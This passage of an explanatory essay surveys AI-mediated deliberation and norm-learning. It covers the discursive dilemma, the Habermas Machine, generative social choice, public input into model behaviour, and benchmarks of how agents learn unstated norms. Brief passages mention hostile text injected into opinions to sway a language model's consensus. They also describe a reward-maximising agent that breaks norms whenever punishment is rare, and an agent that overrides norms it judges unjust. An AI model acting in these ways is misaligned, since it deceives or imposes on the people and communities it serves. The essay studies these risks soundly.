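| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Jean | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A group that decides by majority vote can accept two premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them, even when each member's judgements are consistent. Legal scholars first studied this problem in courts with several judges. The philosopher Philip Pettit named the general version the discursive dilemma.

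This problem can arise when anyone asks a language model to summarise a population's views. A summary that accurately reported all three majority judgements would contradict itself. To write a coherent paragraph, the model would have to drop or soften one of them, and the street's policy might depend on which one.

Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When a group must judge whether each of two premises is true and whether both are, no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgements, give everyone equal weight, apply the same rule to every proposition, and always produce complete and consistent judgements for the group.

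Each solution gives up one of these requirements. The three neighbours could vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. They would then ban the robots, although two of them oppose a ban. If they vote only on the conclusion, they allow the robots but have no agreed reason to apply when someone proposes electric scooters.

The neighbours could also require more than two-thirds support before accepting any proposition. This prevents the contradiction, because if more than two-thirds accepted each premise and more than two-thirds rejected the ban, at least one person would have to hold all three judgements, which are inconsistent. But no judgement in the table has more than two-thirds support, so the street would have no position.

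Discussion might bring the neighbours' views close enough together to remove the problem, but this isn't guaranteed. They could also let someone who has studied accidents decide the first premise, though their judgments on it would then no longer have equal weight. This is easier to defend for the first premise, which is a question of fact, than for the second, which is a normative preference.

### One statement for the whole group

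The Habermas Machine, the Google DeepMind system that Jarrett and colleagues used to test their agents, tries to turn people's written opinions into a single statement that everyone in the group can endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) explains how it does this. One language model drafts many candidate statements. A second predicts how each person would rank them, so the system contains something like an AI representative for every participant. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings to choose which drafts to show the group.

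The participants then rank these drafts themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner. The system uses the criticisms, the original opinions and the winning draft to write revised statements, and the group votes again. The voting rule prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

Tessler and colleagues ran experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five. In one, they compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. The researchers had trained participants as mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement their group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising everyone's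 opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

Revision also helped. In three further sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it simply because they had put more effort into it, so the researchers compared revisions that used people's criticisms with revisions that ignored them, and found that groups preferred the revisions that used the criticisms.

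People's views moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, but did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. When human mediators outperformed the machine, their groups' views also seemed to converge, so mediation may matter more than whether a machine provides it.

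On a scale from disagreement to agreement with the proposal, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to the minority's average share of a group, and 0.36 in the revised statements. The system could still disregard unusual criticisms, as Jarrett and colleagues suspect. Two people out of five who share an objection may move the statement towards their side, while one person's unusual reason is left out. The scale would not detect this omission because it measures only which side a statement favours.

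Tessler and colleagues also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the system does not check facts, so it could produce a well-written statement of a mistaken belief that the group shared.

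In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues discuss what could go wrong if such a system represented far more people. If the second model predicts some people's rankings less accurately than others', for example because they write in non-standard English, the simulated election is unfair even though every vote counts equally. They suggest letting people see and correct their predicted rankings. In a very large group, a system that seeks broad endorsement may produce bland statements, and nobody could easily check whether a statement reflects 1,000 opinions.

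They therefore propose working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of 10, and each table would agree on a statement. Groups of 10 tables would then combine their statements, and a final round would combine the results. People could inspect the statements at each stage. However, working in stages can distort a population's view. If every stage followed its majority, 216 of the 1,000 residents could determine the result, with 6 people at each of 6 tables in each of 6 groups. The Habermas Machine looks for common ground instead of counting majorities, but an opinion that one person holds at each table could still disappear in the first round, even though 100 residents share it.

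*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the system is named after, never made consensus the goal that should structure deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. But the system selects the statement it predicts people will rank highly, which may not be the clearest description of their disagreement.

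### Several statements in proportion to support

Generative social choice, a method that Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces several statements instead of one. It uses a language model to predict how much a person would like a statement, and to write statements that a particular group of people would like. Low and colleagues credit the method with giving AI-mediated deliberation a theoretical foundation.

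To choose *k* statements that represent *n* people, the procedure first looks for the statement that would best satisfy some group of *n*/*k* people. It assigns the statement to that group, sets the group aside and repeats this with everyone else. This guarantees that if at least *n*/*k* people all like some possible statement to a certain degree, at least one of them is assigned a statement she likes at least that much.

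For example, 100 residents might want five statements to describe their views about a street. Sixty want more parking, 20 want to close the street so that children can play, and 20 want to leave it as it is. The five most popular statements could all be demands for parking. Under the guarantee, the 20 people who want a play street can claim one of the five statements, because 100/5 is 20, but a group of 15 could not.

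When the researchers tried the method with 100 US residents, most said that the five statements represented them well. The basic guarantee assumes that the language model's predictions are accurate, so it is only as reliable as the agents discussed in the previous section. Someone also still has to make the decision, because the street cannot be a car park and a playground on the same afternoon. The method seems better suited to showing a council what residents disagree about than to choosing for them.

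Revel and Pénigaud describe the information behind such systems as a "will matrix", a table of what each person thinks of each statement. On Polis, people fill in some of the cells by voting. The Habermas Machine and generative social choice use a language model to predict what the cells contain, which lets them consider statements that nobody has read. But when the model's default opinion influences the predictions, it also affects which statement is chosen.

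### Public input into how models behave

Some developers have used similar methods to decide how a language model should behave towards everyone. In the 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to use Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The researchers turned the statements with enough support into a constitution for training the model.

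Polis sorts people into groups by their votes and looks for statements that different groups accept. It scores each statement by, roughly, multiplying together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose one group has 80 people and another has 20. If 90 per cent of the larger group and 20 per cent of the smaller one support a statement, it has 76 supporters but scores only 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. A statement with 60 per cent support in both groups has only 60 supporters but scores 0.36. This scoring protects the smaller group from the larger one. It also tends to exclude principles on which the groups strongly disagree, so the constitution offers little guidance on them.

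The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on principles that Anthropic had written. The first showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well at mathematics and understanding language. This suggests that public input need not make a model less capable, but it doesn't show that the participants would have recognised the model's behaviour as what they had asked for. OpenAI later asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers and compared their judgements with its existing rules.

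Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI developers already make collective decisions without acknowledging it. In the usual training method, raters compare two answers from a model, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that raters would prefer. When raters disagree, the training process still combines their preferences. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that the standard method implicitly uses the Borda count. A developer might therefore train a model to choose the tree when most people prefer the bench, without considering which rule to use.

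Conitzer and colleagues want developers to use social choice theory to decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it. The theory is hard to apply here because it usually starts from a fixed list of options and voters, while a model can give countless answers to people unlike any of the raters. Developers still need a rule, though, and if they choose one openly, others can at least criticise it.

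### Agents that negotiate with one another

Another approach is to have people's agents write a policy together. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis and colleagues first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents for simulated people worked on rules for swarms of AI agents. A separate model, the Policy Writer, revised a draft after each agent spoke. The agents produced some interesting ideas, such as protections for AI agents that report other agents' behaviour. But every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because all the agents already agreed, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the results.

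Because agreement came this easily, people's satisfaction with general statements may not be good evidence that they were well represented. The researchers therefore switched to the budget negotiations, in which more money for one priority meant less for another, and used agents based on five models. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 got budgets closest to what their principals wanted, and agents based on Mistral Large did worst. If people in a real negotiation chose their own models, their political influence could depend on which one they used.

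The real participants also cared about how hard their agents pushed for what they wanted. Those with less cooperative agents had a more favourable view of being represented, relative to taking part themselves, and one participant with an accommodating agent felt that it had been "steamrolled". However, less cooperative agents had more influence on the budget, so a platform that gives each user the agent she would like best may give the most influence to whoever has the most stubborn agent. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system.

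On a standard satisfaction questionnaire, using an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap between giving one's views to a single model and taking part in person. On the simpler 10-point scale, it closed just over half. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among real people, which they had not tried.

The study provides more evidence about how people experience such a process than about whether it can represent a population. Each real participant's discussion included four simulated people, so no group of real citizens produced a budget. Anthis and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated people probably do not match any particular population. They suggest that very large groups could work through committees of agents and limit how often each agent speaks, but nobody has tested how these measures would affect the outcome.

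### Political parties built from their members' records

A political party already claims to speak for many people who disagree with each other. To represent six Swiss parties, Gudiño-Rosero and two colleagues built an agent for each of 138 members of parliament. They organised the members' votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023, along with party documents, into networks that linked each policy to the member's position and the people it affects. Each party also had its own agent, a digital twin that combined its members' views.

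The researchers tested the twins on 12 proposals that went to popular votes between 2024 and 2026. Each member's agent wrote a position based on the member's actual vote in parliament. The party's twin then wrote four possible statements of up to 200 tokens (about 150 words). The members' agents rated and criticised them, and the twin used the criticisms and the best-rated statement to write the next four. This continued for five rounds.

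To measure how much of a party's disagreement a statement reflected, the researchers sorted the party's members into factions by their past votes. They counted a faction as covered if its agents rated the statement at least 3.75 out of 5 on average, and defined coverage as the share of factions covered. In a party with factions of 5, 4, 2 and 2 members, a statement that satisfies only the two largest factions has 50% coverage, although those two factions contain 9 of the 13 members.

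The researchers compared these statements with the parties' official press releases:

| Party | Proposals on which the twin's statements clearly covered more factions |
|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 |

The comparison favours the twins because the agents that judged the statements had also helped improve them, whereas the press releases received no such feedback. Press releases also have other purposes, such as persuading voters and projecting unity. No member of parliament rated either text.

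The researchers compared the agents' ratings of press releases with ratings that a language model derived from the members' own speeches about the same proposals. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.25 for the Centre and 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. The Centre's good result therefore comes from agents that may not reflect its members' views very well.

In one version of the experiment, each faction wrote its own statement before the party's twin combined them. This increased coverage for the Greens and the Centre but reduced it for the other parties the researchers tested. These mixed results are some evidence that splitting people into smaller groups first is not reliably better or worse.

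Gudiño-Rosero notes that a statement with high coverage, which gives every faction something to recognise, may hide disagreements that voters need to know about when choosing a party. He suggests that the twin should state the party's recommendation and list the points on which its members differ.

### What people can gain by misleading their own agents

All of these systems depend on what people tell them, and people may have reasons not to tell the truth. If two of the three neighbours who want the bench tell their agents to rank the tree last, the tree's Borda score falls from 7 to 5 and the bench wins with 6, even though the agents faithfully report what they were told. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule involves no chance and has at least three possible outcomes, either one person always decides or someone can sometimes do better by misreporting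 her ranking.

Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In the earlier example from Chen and colleagues' model, Alice's preference was 80, Bob's was 30, and their agents moved each halfway towards a guess of 50, so the decision was 52.5. If Alice says 100 instead, her agent reports 75 and the decision rises to 57.5, closer to what she wants. If Bob then says 0, the decision falls to 50, and Alice is worse off than if both had been honest. With more than two people, a platform could remove this incentive by taking the middle report instead of the average, as long as the agents passed on each person's report unchanged.

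In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, simulated people gained more influence by telling their agents to state the exact budget they wanted than by telling them to exaggerate it. The Policy Writer may have discounted extreme demands, but the experiment does not show why exaggeration was less effective or whether real people would find a better way to exaggerate.

Chen and colleagues study people who withhold information from their agents rather than lie to them. Their numerical example shows how much more people reveal when they disagree. In it, an agent gives a person's true preference a weight equal to the share α of it that she reveals, and revealing that share lowers her utility by −ln(1 − α). Suppose Alice's preference is 3 points above the model's guess and Bob's is 3 points below it. Each does best by revealing 8/9 of their preference, and the decision falls halfway between them.

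If both want a decision 3 points above the guess, each reveals only 2/3 of that difference, because some of the benefit of revealing more goes to the other. The decision therefore ends up only 2 points above the guess.

Chen and colleagues analyse only two people, but the problem gets worse if the same average covers a larger group. If *n* people all have preferences 3 points above the model's guess, the first bit of information a person reveals improves the result for her at a rate of 18/*n*, while the burden of revealing it starts at a rate of 1. Once the group has 18 members, nobody has a selfish reason to tell her agent anything, so the decision is the model's guess. Real people would probably reveal more. Millions vote even though one vote rarely decides an election, and many like talking about their opinions. But if a platform relies on long interviews, the model's guess may have the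 most influence over people who think their answers will make no difference.

### When one person runs many agents

Someone who cannot gain much through one agent might create several. Protections against similar drafts, such as the one in the Habermas Machine's voting rule, don't prevent this, because they keep duplicate options from splitting the vote but don't detect duplicate voters. The proportional guarantee of generative social choice is also vulnerable. If one person adds 25 fake participants to a group of 100, each of five statements represents 25 of the 125 participants, so the fake participants are a large enough group to claim a statement of their own.

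A platform can require proof that each agent belongs to a different person, although this makes it harder for people to give political opinions anonymously. It could also invite a random sample of residents instead of accepting anyone who registers. Neither measure stops participants from including hostile text in their opinions, which can sway the consensus that a language model produces.

Checking identities also doesn't help when different people's agents give much the same opinion because they know little about their principals' views on the question, as may have happened on Habermolt. Each agent would have a real person behind it, but the count would show overwhelming support for an opinion that came mostly from the model.

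## What is normative competence, and how could it be measured?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell imagine a retailer's purchasing agent, many of whose decisions depend on what the public regards as wrong. For example, people on social media may have accused a supplier of not paying taxes, a lower court may have found it guilty of this, or it may only have expressed political support for people who refuse to pay. Many communities would treat these cases differently, but the retailer's instruction to consider price, quality and reliability doesn't cover any of them.

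Developers usually try to settle such questions in advance, by training models on people's preferences or on written principles. In a talk called *Alignment is social*, Hadfield rejects both approaches because they misdescribe how humans become aligned with one another. She and her co-authors want agents to have normative competence. To predict what a community will punish, an agent has to notice earlier punishments and work out which behaviour caused them.

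### Why instructions and rules run out

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what each side should do in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, applies this idea to the goals that people give AI systems. A retailer cannot foresee every offer its agent will receive. Even when it can, it may not know the best response or be able to express it as a goal. These gaps can do harm because a system that pursues an incomplete goal may take resources away from whatever the goal leaves out, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argued in 2020. For example, an agent rewarded only for price and delivery might save money by paying small suppliers late.

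Human employees fill such gaps by drawing on the norms and laws around them, so nobody has to tell a buyer not to take bribes. But norms and laws also have gaps. Even a numerical speed limit leaves room for argument if visibility was poor or children were near the road. In another of the essay's cases, a supplier has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer for unpaid bills and wants the money before delivering the next order. The retailer owes the money, but it may be unclear how soon it has to pay, or whether it may press the supplier to deliver first.

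Hadfield and her co-authors argue that better drafting would not remove these gaps. A rule for everyone has to be general, and a general rule cannot decide every case. Communities therefore rely on courts, councils or elders to decide the doubtful ones, and nobody can always predict their decisions. An agent that had memorised every existing rule would still have to predict them.

Learning a community's norms also differs from learning what a person wants. Ruth can tell her agent that she objects to pavement parking, but that doesn't show whether anyone else on the street would criticise a driver who parked there. To find that out, the agent has to study how the group behaves. Knowing a person's preferences also isn't enough to determine which of those preferences are acceptable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes this criticism of expected utility theory, the standard account of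 rational choice.

Language models have learned a good deal about norms from their training text. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) cites a US study in which models estimated everyday norms more accurately than most human participants did. Models did much less well in the paper's own test, which covered 90 societies. More than 25,000 people had rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, were in ten situations each. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then had to estimate each society's average ratings.

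The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in these behaviours. None of the models reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when the researchers asked in Arabic. An agent that relied only on this knowledge would often be wrong about the norms of the society it was working in.

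### A theory of norms that starts with punishment

The essay takes its account of norms from a model that Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast published in 2012. Hadfield and Weingast ask why ordinary people bother to punish those who break norms and how they come to punish the same things, whereas most theories of norms focus on why people comply. Once the members of a group are willing to punish and agree on what to punish, self-interested people comply because they can expect to be punished if they don't.

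Punishment here includes anything that leaves someone worse off for making a choice, such as mockery, criticism or a refusal to do business. The model concerns third-party punishment, in which people punish according to a classification that the whole group shares, whether or not they were harmed themselves. If a driver blocks Jean's gate and she lets down his tyres, she is retaliating, but Omar is acting as a third party if he tells the driver off because the street's residents consider it wrong to block gates.

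Suppose a driver gains 3 points from parking on the pavement and loses 1 point for each neighbour who criticises her. If all four neighbours object, she loses 4 points and stops. If only two object, she loses 2 and carries on, so those two have had an unpleasant conversation without changing her behaviour. The neighbours therefore gain from objecting to the same things, even if some of them would have chosen a different list.

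A group's classification institution is whatever settles that list. It may consist entirely of custom, which a newcomer can learn only from what people do and say. Small bands of foragers seem to have managed this way, through group discussion and mockery. People in larger, more varied groups disagree more often about what counts as wrong, and Hadfield argues that they come to want an identifiable body that can decide. Such a body needs no police if enough people choose to act on its decisions. Hadfield and Weingast show that it can keep this support only if its classifications are, among other things, clear, stable, general and neutral. Legal philosophers had already described the rule of law as having much the same features.

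Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, describe such an institution as producing a correlated equilibrium, in which everyone acts on a shared signal and nobody gains by ignoring it as long as the others follow it. For example, a driver goes on a green light because she expects the cross traffic to stop. Similarly, if everyone else punishes what the court condemns, someone who punishes other things does so alone and achieves little.

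It is less clear why anyone would punish at all, since punishing can leave the punisher worse off, and Hadfield and her co-authors call this an open question. People may have an innate taste for punishing, they may face criticism if they hold back, or they may want to show that the group's order still has support. Only the first explanation depends on human psychology, so the other two could also apply to AI agents.

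### Adam Smith's impartial spectator

The essay compares the thinking that norms require to Adam Smith's idea of the impartial spectator. In Smith's theory, a person judges her own conduct by imagining how a fair and well-informed observer would see it. She learns what this observer would think from real people's reactions, but she does more than predict them. She wants to avoid doing anything that is "the natural and proper object of blame", even if nobody will ever blame her.

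A buyer may correctly predict that nobody will discover a bribe, but her impartial spectator would still condemn her for taking it. The essay therefore distinguishes normative competence from normative compliance, which means keeping to the community's classifications even when a breach would go unpunished. It describes a competent agent as "effective" and a compliant one as "trustworthy."

### A formal definition

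In the essay's notation, a classification scheme *C* assigns 0 or 1 to each pair of situation and action to show whether the community permits that action in that situation. A sanctioning scheme σᵢ gives the probability of each response participant *i* might make to a violation. A joint policy π* describes how everyone behaves, including how they punish. It is an equilibrium if nobody could expect to do better by changing only their own behaviour.

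A newcomer knows none of this, so the essay combines it into a single unknown, θ = (*C*, σ, π*). She starts with a belief about how likely each possible θ is and updates it after each reaction she observes. Her reward is her material gain minus the sanctions she can expect. This is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which an action may be worth taking for what it reveals, even if it lowers her immediate reward.

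Let μ be a distribution over the communities the agent might enter. The agent is ε-normatively competent with respect to μ if its expected total reward is within ε of what an agent that knew θ would get.

Suppose a purchasing agent can save 3 points by showing one supplier another supplier's confidential quote. In half of the communities it might enter, people accept this. In the other half they always punish it, and the sanction costs 10 points. The agent faces the same choice ten times:

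| Agent | Expected total over ten rounds | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the norm from the start | ½ × 30 = 15 | 0 |
| Pays 1 point to ask about the norm, then acts on the answer | 15 − 1 = 14 | 1 |
| Tries it once, and continues only if nobody punishes it | 3 − 5 + ½ × 27 = 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Never shows a quote | 0 | 15 |

If an agent can learn the norm only by risking breaking it, it cannot bring its shortfall below 3.5, however intelligent it is. The essay makes this point in general terms. Asking is worthwhile here if it loses the agent fewer than 3.5 points. The agent that never shows a quote never offends anyone, but it has the largest shortfall, so excessive caution also counts as a lack of competence.

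If people punish only one breach in five, an agent loses an average of 10 × 0.2 = 2 points per breach, which leaves it an average net gain of 1 point. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore show the quote in every round, whether or not the community permits it, and will still be fully competent under the definition. People would have to punish more than 30 per cent of breaches to deter it.

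The essay measures compliance by sanction regret, which is the number of punishable actions an agent takes beyond those in the equilibrium π*. Later actions usually count less. Suppose nobody shows a quote in the equilibrium, and all ten rounds count equally. The agent that breaks the rule every time has a sanction regret of 10, although it can expect only two sanctions. An agent that always follows the rule has a sanction regret of zero but gives up an expected 10 points.

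Rare punishment also makes norms harder to learn. If people punish every breach, one unpunished attempt shows that the action is allowed. If they punish one in five, an unpunished attempt lowers a 50 per cent probability that the action is forbidden only to 44 per cent. After five unpunished attempts, it is still about 25 per cent. An agent designed to comply can't test norms this way, so it has to watch other people or ask them.

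Sanction regret is easy to calculate in a simulation, where the designer chooses *C*. In a real community, the evaluator needs to know which unpunished actions were wrong, and people may disagree about that. The definition also assumes one classification scheme, but people belong to households, workplaces, religious groups and countries that each have their own. According to the essay, a country's constitution can settle some conflicts between these schemes. In the United States, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly, but it may not break federal anti-discrimination law. An agent that buys goods from one country for a retailer in another may find no authority above both countries.

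### Rules with no obvious purpose

An intelligent newcomer might be tempted to ignore norms that have no apparent use. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) imagine an AI system that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers, smoke them over a grill and keep their arrows warm. On nine trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine arrows, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A system that copied only the useful steps would use feathers of any colour and would not smoke them. But the Awá mock the one man who uses bright feathers, and ethnographers report that he does not socialise with the rest of the village.

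Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule silly if obeying it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, however much it means to those who follow it. They argue that such rules can help a group survive. In their model, when an important rule applies, the potential victim gains 1 point if a bystander is willing to punish a breach and loses 1 point otherwise. Ignoring costs, membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of the group would punish breaches. Members estimate this share from the bystanders they meet and leave if it seems too low.

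Group members observe another bystander in every encounter over a silly rule, without putting anything at risk. If nine encounters in ten concern silly rules, a member who has been through ten important encounters has seen 100 bystanders, instead of the 10 she would have seen without silly rules. This reduces the typical error in her estimate from about 16 percentage points to 5.

In simulated groups of 100 members, punishers lost a small number of points in every encounter to show that they were willing to punish. When this loss was very small, groups with many silly rules were less likely to collapse if members wrongly came to believe that few people would punish. When there really were too few punishers, these groups broke up sooner, which was better for members who would otherwise have stayed and lost points. But when punishers lost 0.02 points per encounter, groups with many silly rules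 collapsed quickly. With 19 silly encounters for every important one, a punisher would lose 0.4 points per important encounter.

The simulation contains no real people, so it shows only that silly rules could have this function. If they do, an agent has two reasons to pay attention to them. Breaking them offends people, and watching how people react to small breaches is an easy way to learn whether those people will enforce the rules that matter.

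### Finding out whose word counts

A newcomer may also have to work out which institution a community follows. For example, a sign in a park may forbid ball games that everyone plays. Sarkar and colleagues studied this problem in a simulated orchard, where agents harvest fruit and one or more institutions announce which kinds of harvesting are acceptable. They programmed the existing agents either to follow one of the institutions or to ignore the only one, then added a newcomer based on a language model.

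Some newcomers had a normative module, an extra component that inferred from the other agents' behaviour which institution they treated as authoritative. It then counted that institution's likely sanctions as a reason against an action. Newcomers with the module identified the right institution faster than those without it, and were better at disregarding an institution that nobody followed. The other agents followed a fixed program, so their behaviour was probably easier to interpret than that of a real community, where people may obey an institution on some questions and ignore it on others.

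### Can language models learn an unfamiliar norm?

In principle, a newcomer can learn a norm without seeing anyone punished. Suppose a visitor to a park thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a rule against crossing a patch of grass. If there were a rule, 90 per cent of people would walk round the grass, compared with 10 per cent if there were not. After seeing three people in a row walk round it, she should put the chance of a rule at 88 per cent. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used this method, Bayesian rule induction, in a 2024 model in which agents infer shared rules from one another's behaviour and violations.

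Li and colleagues tested whether language models can learn norms by taking part in a community. In their simulation, a model shares a café, shop or post office with several other figures and has simple errands to run, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Everyone there is subject to a norm that nobody states. The 50 norms are arbitrary, so that the model can't have learned them in training. One might require people to queue in a zigzag, and another might reserve certain doors for people with a certain shirt colour. The figures can break the norm, but anyone who does gets a red cross that everyone can see. After 200 steps, the model has to run new errands using the norm it has inferred, and it succeeds only if it finishes without breaking the actual norm.

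| Participant | Success where it learned the norm | Success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person for each norm | 88% | 88% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's two results show that it had much more trouble learning the norms than following them. The human figure counts only the best result for each norm, out of about four people on average, so it is higher than an average person's would be.

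The models learned mainly from their own punishments. Their beliefs improved less after someone else's punishment, and hardly at all after others behaved correctly. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that people must not move near members of other groups. It kept this belief after seeing others make 173 such moves without a penalty, and revised it only after being penalized itself. Human participants said they had relied mostly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence. These models resemble the agent in the confidential quotes example that learns by trying. If thousands of such agents entered a community, its members would have to tolerate thousands of breaches while the agents learned.

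Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted actions and to judge the actions of others. On norms it had not been trained on, its success rate rose from zero to 13.7 per cent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others. They didn't try this with a larger model.

The sanction is harder to interpret in *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026). A newcomer answers difficult exam questions and can improve its answers by reading the reasoning of two other agents. But those agents reply only "No response." unless the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as including a musical-note symbol or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". Newcomers given only a record of past discussions rarely followed the norm, even when they ran on a Claude Sonnet model.

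Adding a component that looked for norms helped with some norms more than others. When the norm required a particular symbol or phrase, newcomers followed it 61 per cent of the time on average. When it required a word to appear an exact number of times, they followed it only 17 per cent of the time. Some of these failures may come from poor counting rather than from misunderstanding the community.

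Wynn and colleagues then gave the other agents habits that nobody enforced. For example, the norm might require a smiley face, while one of the agents also writes entirely in lowercase. Newcomers copied such habits along with the norm, and many copied them more often than they followed the norm. The researchers next limited answers to 200 words and introduced habits such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying left less room to answer the question. Most newcomers got worse at both the exam questions and the norm, without becoming more selective about what they copied. With the strongest model, both results fell by more than half. Young children also copy pointless actions, but earlier studies found that they do so less when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

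Li and colleagues found less of this confusion. They gave all the other figures an irrelevant habit and retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had learned perfectly. It still succeeded every time on six of them, and never treated the habit as the norm. This test was easier because it used only norms the model had already mastered, and because its sanction, a red cross, is much clearer than a refusal to reply. Many real sanctions are closer to the refusal. For example, a customer who dislikes how a shop behaves may stop coming without saying why.

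Neither experiment can distinguish a compliant agent from one that is only competent. Every breach in NormGym brings a penalty, so an agent that respects the norm and one that only wants to avoid penalties have reason to behave the same way. A test could separate them by making some breaches invisible to the other figures and counting those too.

Matching behaviour is also weak evidence that agents share a norm. People may all carry umbrellas on a wet day without thinking that anyone ought to. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) therefore argues that researchers studying norms among language-model agents should also measure the agents' expectations, including what they think others will do and what they think others expect of them.

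### Competence as good moral reasoning

The philosopher Seth Lazar and his colleagues at the MINT Research Lab at Johns Hopkins University use "normative competence" in another sense, to mean how well a model reasons about right and wrong. Because reasonable people disagree about verdicts, they assess the reasoning whichever verdict the model reaches. They look at whether it identifies what matters in a situation, connects its reasons to features of that situation, turns those reasons into a verdict, and makes judgements that fit together. The lab's projects include studies of how models assign blame, how they judge insurance claims, and whether alignment training damages their moral reasoning.

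In the unpaid taxes case, an agent with Hadfield's kind of competence can predict whether customers and other firms will object if the retailer keeps the supplier. An agent with Lazar's kind notices that an accusation on social media is weaker evidence than a court's finding, and can explain why this should affect the decision. An agent could have either ability without the other. A thoughtful foreigner may reason well about the supplier's guilt without knowing that people in the town stopped caring about unpaid taxes years ago. A cynical local may predict everyone's reactions but think none of them are justified.

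The two abilities also need different tests. Events can show that a prediction about punishment was wrong, but someone has to judge the quality of moral reasoning. In one project, the lab is studying whether language models can write marking schemes as good as philosophers'. The lab's overview notes that it is easier to show incompetence than to prove competence. It also warns that a model may reason well when asked a moral question but fail to notice the same issue while doing a task. The purchasing agent would need to notice such issues without being asked about them.

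### When the norm is unjust

An agent that predicts and avoids punishment will adapt to bad norms as readily as to good ones. For much of the twentieth century, a restaurant owner in the American South who served Black and white customers together could expect to lose business, or worse. A competent agent managing the restaurant would have kept it segregated because it predicted these consequences, while a compliant agent would have kept it segregated even if nobody had been watching.

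Hadfield and her co-authors reply in part that their theory explains how any normative order, good or bad, holds together. They call an order democratic only if its classifications reflect the equal worth of its members and those members can change them. They also want agents to distinguish a deliberate breach that contests a norm from a mere failure to follow it. They say agents should avoid incurring "(fair)" punishment and should help impose it. The word "fair" is important here because neither *C* nor σ contains any information about which punishments are fair.

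Edelman and colleagues, who also write about "normatively competent agents", want an agent to consider whether people could justify a norm, or a way of enforcing it, to one another. Their example is an AI moderator that removes every slur, which punishes members of a minority who have reclaimed one. Considering such justifications takes the kind of moral reasoning that Lazar's group studies. But an agent that overrides whatever it judges unjust may impose its own opinions on the community, much as Fulay and colleagues' trustees drifted towards their models' default positions.

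The objection applies more to compliance than to competence. Someone who intends to defy an unjust norm still needs to know what the norm is and what will happen if they defy it, as does a retailer deciding whether to resist a local official. It seems reasonable to want agents that predict norms accurately, and to let people decide which norms their agents must follow.

### Fear of punishment and respect for people

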